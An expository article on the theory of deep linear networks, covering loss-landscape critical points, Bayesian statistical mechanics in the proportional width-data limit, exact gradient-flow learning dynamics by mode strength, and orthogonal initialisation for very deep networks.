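# Deep linear networks when width and data grow together: learning dynamics, order parameters and statistical mechanics

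## What is a deep linear network, and why let width and data grow together?

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights. In networks used in practice, the layer then applies a nonlinear function to each result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A deep linear network omits this second step. It multiplies an input vector by one weight matrix after another, so its output is a linear function of its input however many matrices there are. This makes it a poor choice for tasks such as recognising images, but theorists study it because its training is still nonlinear in the weights and because it is the main deep model whose training they can solve exactly.

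With $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units each and a single output, the network computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0N^L}}\;a^\top W_L\cdots W_1\,x=\theta^\top x .$$

The input $x$ has $N_0$ components, $W_1,\dots,W_L$ are the hidden weight matrices, and $a$ is the vector of readout weights. The square root keeps the output at order one as the layers get wider. The output depends on the weights only through the vector $\theta$, which has just $N_0$ entries.

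Training fits the network to $P$ examples, each an input $x^\mu$ with a label $y^\mu$, by reducing the squared loss $\frac12\sum_\mu (f(x^\mu)-y^\mu)^2$. If the loss reaches zero, the network interpolates its data. Interpolation requires the $N_0$ entries of $\theta$ to satisfy $P$ linear equations, so with generic labels it is possible only for $P\le N_0$, whatever the hidden width. When $P$ is smaller than $N_0$, infinitely many vectors solve the equations, and the shortest of them, $\theta_*$, is the minimum-norm interpolant.

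| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | depth | number of hidden layers |
| $N$ | width | units in each hidden layer |
| $N_0$ | input dimension | components of each input |
| $P$ | | number of training examples |
| $\alpha=P/N$ | load | training examples per hidden unit |
| $\alpha_0=P/N_0$ | data density | training examples per input dimension |
| $\kappa=N/N_0$ | width ratio | equal to $\alpha_0/\alpha$ |

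In the proportional limit $N$, $N_0$ and $P$ all go to infinity while their ratios, and normally the depth, stay fixed.

### One linear map, many factorisations

The product of the weight matrices is itself a matrix, so depth doesn't let the network represent any new functions. A hidden layer narrower than both input and output can even rule out some functions, because it limits the rank of the product. But depth does change the loss as a function of the weights. In a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices $A$ and $B$, any invertible matrix $C$ gives a second pair, $AC$ and $C^{-1}B$, with the same product and therefore the same loss.

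The loss of a deep linear network can be non-convex even when every layer has only one unit. With two weights and multiplication by 1 as the target, the loss is $\frac12(w_2w_1-1)^2$. It is zero at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but $\frac12$ halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, whereas a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. The origin is a saddle point, because the gradient vanishes there but the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if their signs differ.

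Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that in a linear network with one hidden layer, every critical point (a place where the gradient vanishes) is either a global minimum or a saddle. The loss is convex in each weight matrix when the other is fixed, but not in both together. The principal directions of the best unconstrained linear fit to the data are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of its outputs. At a full-rank critical point, a network with $N$ hidden units reproduces this fit along exactly $N$ of these directions, and its loss is the total variance of the labels minus the sum of the corresponding eigenvalues. Choosing the $N$ largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum, unique up to the matrix $C$, and every other choice gives a saddle. With ten inputs, ten outputs and three hidden units there are 120 choices, so there is one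 minimum and 119 full-rank saddles, plus further saddles of lower rank. In a companion paper, Baldi warned that so many saddles might still slow gradient descent, since the lower the loss at a saddle, the fewer directions lead down from it.

Baldi and Hornik stated the result for deeper networks without a proof. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that for any depth and any widths, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. Depth does make the saddles worse, because with two or more hidden layers some saddles have no direction of negative curvature, whereas with one hidden layer every saddle has at least one. For example, all second derivatives of the loss $\frac12(w_3w_2w_1-1)^2$ vanish at the origin, so an algorithm that searches for negative curvature finds none there.

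Kawaguchi's theorem assumes that the $N_0\times N_0$ matrix of input correlations has full rank, which requires $P\ge N_0$, whereas most of the theory of the proportional limit concerns $\alpha_0<1$. A theorem in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) covers that case. It requires only that the hidden layers be at least as wide as the input or the output, and that the loss, as a function of the product matrix, have no critical points except global minima. Squared loss meets the second condition at any $\alpha_0$. As the paper's title indicates, though, even slight nonlinearity in the units can create bad local minima.

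*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, sorts the critical points by the rank of the product of the weight matrices. A critical point is a global minimum if this rank equals the number of outputs and a saddle if it is lower. The standard example of a saddle is the point where all weights are zero. In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) reprove Baldi and Hornik's result under simpler assumptions and describe a "critical thalweg", a valley line that contains all the critical points. In their experiments, gradient descent drifts towards this line, and the loss keeps falling along it.

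### A distribution over trained networks

Since so many weight settings interpolate the data, "the trained network" needs a definition. One option is to follow a particular algorithm from a particular start. Another is to describe all the trained networks at once by a probability distribution, and this is what Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, do. Write $\Theta$ for all the weights together and give each setting the cost

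$$E(\Theta)=\frac12\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\bigl(f(x^\mu)-y^\mu\bigr)^2+\frac{T}{2\sigma^2}\|\Theta\|^2 ,$$

with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Physicists know this as a Gibbs distribution at temperature $T$. The factor $T$ in the second term cancels in the exponent, which leaves a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight, whatever the temperature. That Gaussian is the prior, the distribution before any data arrive. The whole expression is therefore a Bayesian posterior, the prior reweighted by how well each setting fits. As $T$ goes to zero, only weights that minimise the training error keep any probability, and among those the prior favours small ones.

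The posterior also describes the result of training with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive it as the distribution that the weights settle into. Ordinary training stops long before this equilibrium and uses other kinds of noise, so the posterior leaves out biases that come from the training algorithm. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, accept this limitation. They argue that at low temperature the posterior typically generalises about as well as trained networks do, and that theorists who use it don't have to choose learning rates and schedules.

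The calculation centres on the partition function, $Z=\int d\Theta\,e^{-E/T}$, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If a small term proportional to the prediction $f(x)$ is added to the exponent, the first and second derivatives of $\log Z$ with respect to the term's strength give the mean and variance of that prediction. The integral is hard because the exponent contains a product of $L+1$ weight matrices. But the exponent is quadratic in any one layer when the others are fixed, for the same reason that Baldi and Hornik's loss is convex in each matrix separately. The integral over that layer is therefore Gaussian and has a closed form.

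Li and Sompolinsky start with the readout weights. Once they have integrated those out, the hidden weights affect the fit only through the kernel of the top layer,

$$K_L=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}X_L^\top X_L ,$$

where the columns of $X_L$ hold that layer's responses to the $P$ training inputs. Each entry of this $P\times P$ matrix measures how similarly the layer responds to two examples. For given hidden weights and $T\to0$, the prediction at a new input $x$ is Gaussian, with

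$$\text{mean}=k^\top K_L^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=K_L(x,x)-k^\top K_L^{-1}k ,$$

where $k$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs, $K_L(x,x)$ is the similarity of $x$ to itself, and $y$ lists the labels. Both formulas contain the inverse of the kernel.

Averaging over the hidden weights as well splits the expected test error into the squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average prediction and the true label, and the predictor variance, which is the spread of predictions across the posterior. Hanin and Zlokapa (2023), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, explain this geometrically by dividing $\theta$ into a part within the span of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to it. Interpolation forces the first part to equal $\theta_*$. The second part points in a uniformly random direction, so it averages to zero and contributes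 only variance, which depends on the distribution of its length. Without hidden layers, the two parts are independent under the prior, and the labels don't affect the distribution of that length. With even one hidden layer, the entries of $\theta$ are correlated under the prior because they share the same readout weights. A longer label vector then makes a long perpendicular part more likely, so a deep linear network can adapt to its data in a way that plain linear regression cannot.

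### Infinite width with a fixed training set

The usual way to simplify the problem is to make the hidden layers infinitely wide while keeping the training set fixed. Each unit then sums many independent random contributions, so by the central limit theorem the outputs of a randomly initialised network are jointly Gaussian, as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) explains. A random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process, and its kernel determines it completely. In a linear network, each layer simply multiplies the previous layer's kernel by $\sigma^2$, so $K_L=\sigma^{2L}K_0$, where $K_0=\frac{\sigma^2}{N_0}X^\top X$ is the kernel of the raw inputs.

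Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the posterior converges along with the prior as the width grows, provided the dataset stays fixed. They also checked this without approximations for a nonlinear network with three hidden layers. At each of four widths, they drew two million weight settings from the prior, accepted or rejected each according to how well it fitted a small dataset, and compared the accepted networks' predictions with those of the Gaussian process. At width 1000 the two were indistinguishable.

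The limit simplifies the theory, but its kernel depends on the inputs and the architecture, not on the labels. Helias and colleagues describe the result as a theory without feature learning, in which the hidden layers represent the data in the same way whatever the task. The mean-field scaling, which shrinks the output as the width grows, allows feature learning even at infinite width. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) points out that the limit assumes far more units in a layer than training examples, while in practice the two numbers are usually comparable.

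A theory for fixed $P$ can fail for large $P$ even when the network is also large, as the example of a random kernel shows.

### A kernel with accurate entries and wrong eigenvalues

Let $G$ be an $N\times P$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, whose rows are the values of $N$ features on $P$ examples, and let $K=\frac1N G^\top G$ be the corresponding kernel. This is the kernel of the first hidden layer before training, at $\sigma^2=1$, when the inputs are mutually perpendicular and have squared length $N_0$. The average of $K$ is the identity matrix, and $K$ converges to it as $N\to\infty$ with $P$ fixed.

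Now let $N=10{,}000$ and $P=2{,}500$, so that $\alpha=1/4$. The formula that Baglioni and colleagues quote for such matrices gives a variance of $2/N$ for each diagonal entry and $1/N$ for every other entry. The diagonal entries are therefore 1 give or take 0.014, and the rest are 0 give or take 0.01. Examined one at a time, the entries look as if the network had reached the infinite-width limit.

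The eigenvalues do not agree. For the identity they would all equal 1, but for $K$ they spread over the range

$$(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\quad\text{to}\quad(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2 ,$$

which at $\alpha=1/4$ runs from 0.25 to 2.25. Growing the matrix at fixed $\alpha$ makes every entry more accurate and leaves this range where it is.

The reason is the number of directions. For any unit vector $v$ picked in advance, $v^\top Kv$ is again 1 give or take 0.014. But an eigenvector depends on the matrix itself, and among 2,500 dimensions there is always some direction along which millions of tiny errors add up instead of cancelling. With only ten examples, the errors could add up far less, and all the eigenvalues would lie within about six per cent of 1.

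Predictions depend on the inverse kernel, so the small eigenvalues of $K$ affect them most. The average eigenvalue of $K$ is still 1, but the average inverse eigenvalue is $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.33 at $\alpha=0.25$. For labels chosen independently of the features and scaled to squared length $P$, $\frac1P y^\top K^{-1}y$ tends to the same value, a third above its infinite-width value. At $\alpha=0.9$ it would be ten times the infinite-width value.

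The limits of large $N$ and large $P$ do not commute, so the average inverse of the kernel depends on how they are taken. If $N$ goes to infinity first, the average inverse is 1 and stays at 1 however large $P$ then becomes. If both go to infinity at a fixed ratio $\alpha = P/N$ below 1, it is $1/(1-\alpha)$. If $P$ goes to infinity at fixed $N$, the kernel has no inverse once $P$ exceeds $N$, because its rank is at most $N$. Hanin and Zlokapa make the same point about input dimension, number of examples, width and depth, and argue that this is why earlier theories missed part of their joint effect.

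The example concerns untrained features. Training changes the kernel further, and this change also depends on the load. Li and Sompolinsky observe that when $N>P$, the readout weights can fit the data on top of random hidden layers. When $N<P$, the responses of the $N$ hidden units span too few dimensions to contain a generic set of labels, so training has to change the hidden weights until the labels fall within that span. A theory with $\alpha=0$ does not cover this second regime.

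### Order parameters, and where the limit comes from

Growing $N$ and $P$ together thus keeps effects that the infinite-width limit loses, but it also removes the fixed kernel that made that limit easy, so we need something to replace it. Physicists replace descriptions that are too detailed to use with order parameters, which are quantities that stop fluctuating as a system grows and that determine its large-scale behaviour. The standard example is the magnetisation of a piece of iron.

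Both parts of the definition are necessary. A single entry of the kernel above stops fluctuating but gives no information about the eigenvalues. The average inverse eigenvalue also stops fluctuating, and it determines how hard a generic set of labels is to fit.

The full kernel is too large to be a good candidate. With 2,500 examples it has about 3.1 million distinct entries, against 100 million weights in one hidden matrix of width 10,000. If the number of examples and the width both double, the entries and the weights both roughly quadruple, so the kernel does not shrink relative to the network it is supposed to summarise. Baglioni and colleagues raise this objection to theories of nonlinear networks that retain a $P\times P$ matrix for every layer. The coupled equations in these theories are also hard to solve numerically. For a deep linear network with one output, a single number is enough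 to serve as the summary.

The fixed-ratio limit is older than deep learning. In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner asked how many random examples a single artificial neuron can classify correctly. As Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Neural networks*, she treated the volume of weight vectors that classify all $P$ examples correctly as a partition function, and let $P$ and the number of inputs grow in proportion. A single neuron has no hidden layer, so the fixed ratio is $\alpha_0$. The volume shrinks to zero at $\alpha_0=2$ for continuous weights and at about 0.83 for weights restricted to $\pm1$. In later versions, where the examples come from a "teacher" neuron, the order parameters are overlaps, which are scaled dot products between two solutions or between a solution and the teacher.

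Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, used the Gibbs distribution with a temperature and gave a general reason for the proportional scaling. For the test error to fall by an amount that doesn't vanish as the network grows, the number of examples should grow in proportion to the number of independently adjustable weights. In a deep linear network this argument still supports $P\propto N_0$, even though each hidden matrix has $N^2$ weights, because all the weights combine into the $N_0$ entries of $\theta$. For nonlinear networks, Baglioni and colleagues mention faster growth of the data as a possibility.

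The eigenvalue range in the example has the same origin. *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (Krogh and Hertz, 1990) studied a single linear neuron learning from a linear teacher. The learning dynamics depend on the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix. The nonzero ones, which are also the nonzero eigenvalues of a $P\times P$ kernel, lie between $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_0})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{\alpha_0})^2$. Starting from zero weights, the test error falls from 1 to $1-\alpha_0$ when there are fewer examples than inputs, and to zero when there are more. The slowest part of the learning takes a time $1/(1-\sqrt{\alpha_0})^2$. At $\alpha_0=1$ this time diverges, and the error falls only as one over the square root of time.

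Li and Sompolinsky extended this limit to networks with hidden layers, with $\alpha$ and $\alpha_0$ both finite. Their calculation holds for a given training set and assumes no particular statistics for inputs or labels, whereas the older calculations averaged over random examples. It is this general because it describes only the equilibrium. The earlier solutions of gradient descent in deep linear networks follow the weights through time, but they require restrictive assumptions about the starting weights and simplified data.

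## How does a deep linear network learn over time?

A deep linear network that starts with small weights learns the strongest relation between its inputs and outputs first and the weaker ones later. The training error stays almost flat for a long time, drops quickly when the network learns a relation, and then flattens again until the next one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived a formula for this time course in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

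### From weight matrices to modes

Take a network with one hidden layer and $M$ outputs, which computes $W_2W_1x$. Here $W_1$ is an $N\times N_0$ matrix, $W_2$ is $M\times N$, and Saxe and colleagues leave out the scaling by width. Each step of gradient descent moves both matrices a little way down the slope of the squared loss. When the learning rate $\lambda$ is small, the steps blur into a smooth motion called gradient flow:

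$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top\bigl(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\bigr),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=\bigl(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\bigr)W_1^\top .$$

Time $t$ counts passes through the training set, and $\tau=1/\lambda$. The data enter only through the input correlations $\Sigma_{xx}=\sum_\mu x^\mu x^{\mu\top}$ and the input-output correlations $\Sigma_{yx}=\sum_\mu y^\mu x^{\mu\top}$, so two training sets that share these matrices give identical learning curves. The bracket is the part of the input-output correlations that the network does not yet reproduce. Each weight matrix changes at a rate that depends on the other one, so the equations contain products of three weights, which makes them hard to solve.

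Saxe and colleagues first assume whitened inputs, which have been transformed so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the identity matrix. This requires $P\ge N_0$. With fewer examples, perpendicular inputs of unit length work equally well, because gradient descent never changes how $W_1$ acts on directions outside their span.

All the remaining information about the task is in $\Sigma_{yx}$, and the singular value decomposition splits it into parts:

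$$\Sigma_{yx}=\sum_k s_k\,q_kv_k^\top .$$

The $v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the $q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the $s_k$ are positive numbers in decreasing order. Each term, called a mode, pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and $s_k$ is the strength of the link. There are at most $M$ modes, so a network with one output has only one.

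Now describe the weights in terms of these patterns. Let $\mathbf a_k=W_1v_k$ be the response of the hidden layer to input pattern $k$, and let $\mathbf b_k=W_2^\top q_k$ be the weights from the hidden layer to output pattern $k$. Both are vectors with $N$ entries. Their dot product $\mathbf a_k\cdot\mathbf b_k$ is the strength with which the network currently links the two patterns, and training should bring it to $s_k$. In these variables gradient flow becomes

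$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf a_k}{dt}=(s_k-\mathbf a_k\cdot\mathbf b_k)\,\mathbf b_k-\sum_{j\ne k}(\mathbf a_k\cdot\mathbf b_j)\,\mathbf b_j,$$

$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf b_k}{dt}=(s_k-\mathbf a_k\cdot\mathbf b_k)\,\mathbf a_k-\sum_{j\ne k}(\mathbf b_k\cdot\mathbf a_j)\,\mathbf a_j .$$

As long as a mode is weaker in the network than in the data, the term containing $s_k$ makes $\mathbf a_k$ and $\mathbf b_k$ grow and turn towards each other. Saxe and colleagues call this cooperation. The sums describe competition between modes. If $\mathbf a_k$ overlaps with $\mathbf b_j$ for a different mode $j$, input pattern $k$ produces some of output pattern $j$, and gradient descent corrects this error by removing the overlap. Competition stops once the vectors of different modes are perpendicular.

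### A start that separates the modes

Competition between modes makes the equations intractable, so Saxe and colleagues choose initial weights that avoid it. They pick perpendicular unit vectors in the hidden layer, one per mode, and place both $\mathbf a_k$ and $\mathbf b_k$ along the $k$-th vector. All overlaps between different modes are then zero, so the sums vanish and each $\mathbf a_k$ and $\mathbf b_k$ changes only in length. The overlaps therefore stay zero throughout training.

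Each mode now needs only two numbers, the lengths $a$ and $b$ of its two vectors. They obey

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Multiplying the equation for $a$ by $a$ and the equation for $b$ by $b$ gives the same right-hand side. So $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the same rate, and $a^2-b^2$ stays constant during training. The pair $(a,b)$ therefore moves along a hyperbola until it reaches $ab=s$. Saxe and colleagues explain that $a^2-b^2$ is conserved because of a symmetry in the loss, which doesn't change when $a$ is multiplied by any nonzero number and $b$ is divided by it. This is the one-mode version of the freedom to insert a matrix $C$ between two layers.

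If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, and the mode strength $u=ab$ satisfies

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)=2u(s-u).$$

Growth is slow at the start because $u$ is small and slow at the end because $s-u$ is small. The variables separate, and integrating from a starting strength $\epsilon$ gives

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-\epsilon)}{\epsilon\,(s-u)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/\epsilon}.$$

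This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from $\epsilon$ up to $s$. It reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\Bigl(\frac{s}{\epsilon}-1\Bigr),$$

a formula that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, a companion paper for cognitive scientists, state along with the length of the steep part, about $2\tau/s$. Starting strength enters only through a logarithm, so the time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

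Suppose a task has one mode of strength 4 and one of strength 1, and both start at $\epsilon=0.001$. The strong mode reaches half its value at $\frac{\tau}{8}\ln 3999\approx1.04\tau$ and the weak one at $\frac{\tau}{2}\ln 999\approx3.45\tau$. In a network without a hidden layer, the single weight matrix obeys $\tau\,du/dt=s-u$ for every mode, so each mode covers the same fraction of its distance to $s$ in the same time.

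| Time | Strong mode ($s=4$) | Weak mode ($s=1$) | Either mode, no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| $2\tau$ | over 99% | 5% | 86% |
| $3\tau$ | over 99% | 29% | 95% |
| $4\tau$ | over 99% | 75% | 98% |
| $5\tau$ | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

At $2\tau$ the network with a hidden layer has essentially finished learning one mode and hardly begun the other. Smaller starting weights make the stages sharper. Making $\epsilon$ a thousand times smaller moves the half-way times to $1.90\tau$ and $6.91\tau$, but the steep parts still last about $0.5\tau$ and $2\tau$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the steep part's share of the total time also goes to zero.

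Classification accuracy can improve during the initial plateau in the loss, because a classifier picks the largest output, and that output can be the right one while all outputs are still tiny. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that a deep linear network with vanishingly small starting weights can classify in the same way as the final least-squares solution before its loss has changed appreciably.

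### Does it work from random weights?

The aligned start requires computing the modes of the data first, whereas training normally starts from random weights. Small random weights should still behave similarly. While all weights are small, products of three of them are negligible, and the equations reduce to $\tau\,d\mathbf a_k/dt=s_k\mathbf b_k$ and $\tau\,d\mathbf b_k/dt=s_k\mathbf a_k$. The sum $\mathbf a_k+\mathbf b_k$ then grows exponentially and the difference shrinks at the same rate, so the two vectors of a mode become nearly parallel and nearly equal in length before the network has learned much. The vectors of different modes are still only roughly perpendicular, so some competition between modes remains.

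Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 perpendicular inputs, each with a list of 1,000 features as its target. They generated the features from a five-level binary tree with the 32 inputs at its tips, so that neighbouring inputs had similar features. The hidden layer had 32 units, the learning rate was 0.0005 and the starting mode strength was one millionth. They trained a linear network from small random weights, and also a nonlinear one whose hidden units apply the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs. To get mode strengths for the tanh network, they computed the correlation between its outputs and the inputs during training and measured how much of each mode that correlation contained.

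Saxe and colleagues describe the formula as a reasonable approximation to both kinds of network, although the simulated modes lag behind it. They measured this lag over 100 random starts as a fraction of the predicted half-way time, and they attribute it to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, to the nonlinearity. They add that the good match for tanh probably depends on the problem. A tanh unit is nearly linear when its input is small, so the solution may describe early training well and then lose accuracy as the weights grow. In the companion paper, they trained ten linear networks from different random starts on a smaller tree with three distinct mode strengths and 10,000 features, and all ten stayed close to the predicted curves.

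### Coarse categories before fine ones

The tree in that experiment comes from developmental psychology. Children generally learn to tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish, and their knowledge can change little for a while and then reorganise suddenly. Earlier simulations of nonlinear networks had reproduced both patterns without explaining them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derive both patterns from the modes.

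Each input in their model stands for an item, such as a canary, and each output for a property, such as being able to fly. To generate one property, they assign $+1$ or $-1$ to the root of a tree by a coin flip and pass the value down the branches, changing its sign with a small probability on each. Each tip of the tree is an item, and the value there determines whether the item has the property. Repeating this independently for every property gives a dataset in which items with a recent common ancestor share most of their properties.

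When there are many properties, the modes of such data follow the tree. Every mode distinguishes the branches below a single node and contains no information about splits at other levels. Its strength depends only on the level $l$ of the distinction:

$$s_l=\sqrt{MP\sum_{k\ge l}\frac{c_k-c_{k-1}}{n_k}} .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of nodes at level $k$, $c_k$ is the average similarity of two items whose last common ancestor is at that level, and $c_{-1}=0$. The sum loses a positive term with each step down the tree, so finer distinctions always have weaker modes. For the 32-item experiment, with sign changes on a tenth of the branches, $c_k=0.64^{5-k}$. This and the formula for the half-way time give the following schedule.

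| Distinction | Number of modes | Strength $s$ | Passes to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 1 | 81 | 225 |
| First split | 1 | 56 | 319 |
| Second split | 2 | 47 | 379 |
| Third split | 4 | 38 | 464 |
| Fourth split | 8 | 29 | 599 |
| Fifth split | 16 | 19 | 883 |

The hidden layer changes on the same schedule. Apart from an arbitrary rotation, the hidden response to item $i$ has the component $\sqrt{u_k}$ times the $i$-th entry of $v_k$ for each mode $k$, so two items have nearly the same hidden response until the network learns a mode that separates them. Saxe and colleagues use this to explain another finding about children, who extend a new fact to fewer things as they get older. Suppose the network learns that a pine has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. It will then predict the property for any item whose hidden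 response resembles the pine's, which means nearly every item early in training and only the pine's close relatives later.

Learning in stages can also produce temporary mistakes that no example supports. Suppose a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, which for the canary is flying. If 1 marks a property that is present and 0 one that is absent, the modes have strengths $\sqrt7$ (what all items share), $\sqrt3$ (animals against plants), 1 (canary against salmon) and 1 (oak against rose). The network's prediction for whether a salmon can fly is a sum of contributions from these modes. Once learned, the shared mode and the animal-plant mode each add $\frac14$, and the canary-salmon mode subtracts $\frac12$. The final prediction is correctly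 zero, but the network learns the two stronger modes first. At that stage, it has learned that some animals fly but not which ones. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the prediction rises to about 0.43 at $3.5\tau$ and then falls.

Saxe and colleagues compare this to children saying that worms have bones. The total error over all items and properties never increases during these episodes. A network without a hidden layer can't have such episodes, because all its modes rise together and every prediction moves steadily from its starting value to its final one.

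It is less clear how much this tells us about children. The agreement is qualitative, and Saxe and colleagues write that a linear model barely scratches the surface of semantic cognition. People also learn names for categories of middling breadth, such as "bird", faster than names for broader or narrower ones, whereas the network always learns the broadest distinction fastest on tree data of this kind. Saxe and colleagues reproduce the mid-level advantage, but only with a different pattern of similarity, in which items from different mid-level categories are negatively correlated. They also point out that the naming results come from older children than the coarse-to-fine results, so the two need not conflict.

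### More layers

With $L$ hidden layers there are $L+1$ weight matrices. Saxe and colleagues extend the aligned start by requiring that the output directions of each matrix be the input directions of the next, so a signal in one mode passes through the whole network without leaking into the others. The hidden layers may have different widths. If a mode starts with the same strength in every matrix, then $u$ is the $(L+1)$-th power of that strength, and

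$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=(L+1)\,u^{2L/(L+1)}\,(s-u).$$

Setting $L=0$ gives back $s-u$, and $L=1$ gives $2u(s-u)$. As $L$ grows, the power of $u$ approaches 2, which slows early learning: at $u=0.001$, $u^2$ is a thousand times smaller than $u$. The factor $L+1$ speeds learning up, and at a fixed learning rate it would make the number of passes go to zero as the depth goes to infinity.

That result holds only for infinitely small steps. With finite steps, gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate is too large for the curvature of the loss, and the largest curvature a mode meets is itself proportional to $L+1$. The best learning rate therefore falls as one over the depth and cancels the speed-up. With the best rate at each depth, an infinitely deep network takes longer than one with a single hidden layer by

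$$t_\infty-t_1\approx c\Bigl(\frac{s}{\epsilon}-1\Bigr),$$

where $c$ is the same constant for both networks. So even at infinite depth the delay is finite.

It can still be large. For $s=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, getting to within 0.001 of the target takes about $14c$ with one hidden layer and about $1{,}013c$ with infinitely many. If the starting strength is instead $\epsilon=0.5$, the two times are $6.9c$ and $7.9c$. Extra layers therefore add little time if the modes have substantial strength at the start, but a great deal if they don't. These times are measured in passes through the data, and each pass takes more computation in a deeper network.

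Saxe and colleagues checked the prediction on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using 50,000 training images of 784 pixels each. They trained networks with ten outputs and between 1 and 98 hidden layers of 1,000 units, all from aligned starts with strength 0.001. For each depth they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that learned fastest. As predicted, the learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell as one over the depth.

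### Starting weights for very deep networks

The initial weights should therefore give every mode a substantial starting strength. Before 2013, a common method was to draw each weight of an $N\times N$ matrix from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$, which on average preserves the length of a vector that passes through. On MNIST, Saxe and colleagues found that learning time grew with depth when they used random weights scaled to preserve length. When they started each layer from a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, learning time did not depend on depth.

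The reason is that preserving the average length does not preserve every length. The squared singular values of a large square Gaussian matrix, which are the factors by which it multiplies squared lengths along its principal directions, range from 0 to 4, the same range as for a random kernel at $\alpha=1$. Multiplying many such matrices widens the spread much further. Saxe and colleagues computed these products numerically for $N=1000$ and found that most singular values become vanishingly small while a few become very large. The product therefore stretches signals greatly along a few directions and nearly erases them along the rest, and the same happens to error signals passed back to the early layers. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so all its singular values are exactly 1 at any depth.

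Saxe and colleagues call this property dynamical isometry. Their evidence that an orthogonal start speeds up learning comes from experiment, because their exact solution assumes that the ends of the network are aligned with the patterns in the data, which an orthogonal start doesn't ensure. They also found that nonlinear networks can keep much of the isometry. In a tanh network with 100 layers of orthogonal weights, all multiplied by a common gain, a sizeable share of the singular values stayed within a moderate range when the gain was 1. At lower gains signals died out, and at higher gains the singular values spread, though the spread was fairly mild at a gain of 1.1. Later researchers calculated the full distribution of singular values in nonlinear networks and, as Gabrié and colleagues recount, used isometric starting weights to train convolutional networks of 10,000 layers without the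 usual normalisation tricks.

Pretraining offers another route to strong modes. At the time, researchers often trained each layer to reproduce its own input before training the whole network on the real task, and nobody had worked out why this sped up learning. In a linear network, a layer trained this way learns to pass on each principal component of the inputs (each main direction in which they vary) with a strength near 1. This helps with the real task if those components match its input patterns $v_k$, because the network then starts close to the aligned state. To test a dataset for this match, one can check whether $V^\top\Sigma_{xx}V$ is nearly diagonal, where the columns of $V$ are the $v_k$, as it is for MNIST. Saxe and colleagues found that a five-layer linear network with 200 units per hidden layer learned faster with pretraining than from small random weights, even counting the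 pretraining time. They don't expect the explanation to carry over fully to nonlinear networks.

### What the solution assumes

The formula for $u(t)$ applies to linear units trained with squared-error loss, and it depends on five further assumptions, some of which fail more easily than others.

- *Small steps.* The learning rate must be far below one over the largest mode strength. When each step uses a random batch of examples, the steps also contain noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that networks still learn the modes in order of strength and only take longer over each. Their theory assumes aligned and balanced weights, but in their experiments its predictions hold qualitatively without either.
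- *Plain gradient descent.* Some optimizers replace the gradient matrix with one whose singular values are all equal, an idea behind the optimizer Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version and finds that all unfinished modes then grow at the same rate. The time to finish a mode is proportional to $\sqrt s$, so the weakest modes finish first. Strongest-first learning is therefore a property of gradient descent and not of the network alone.
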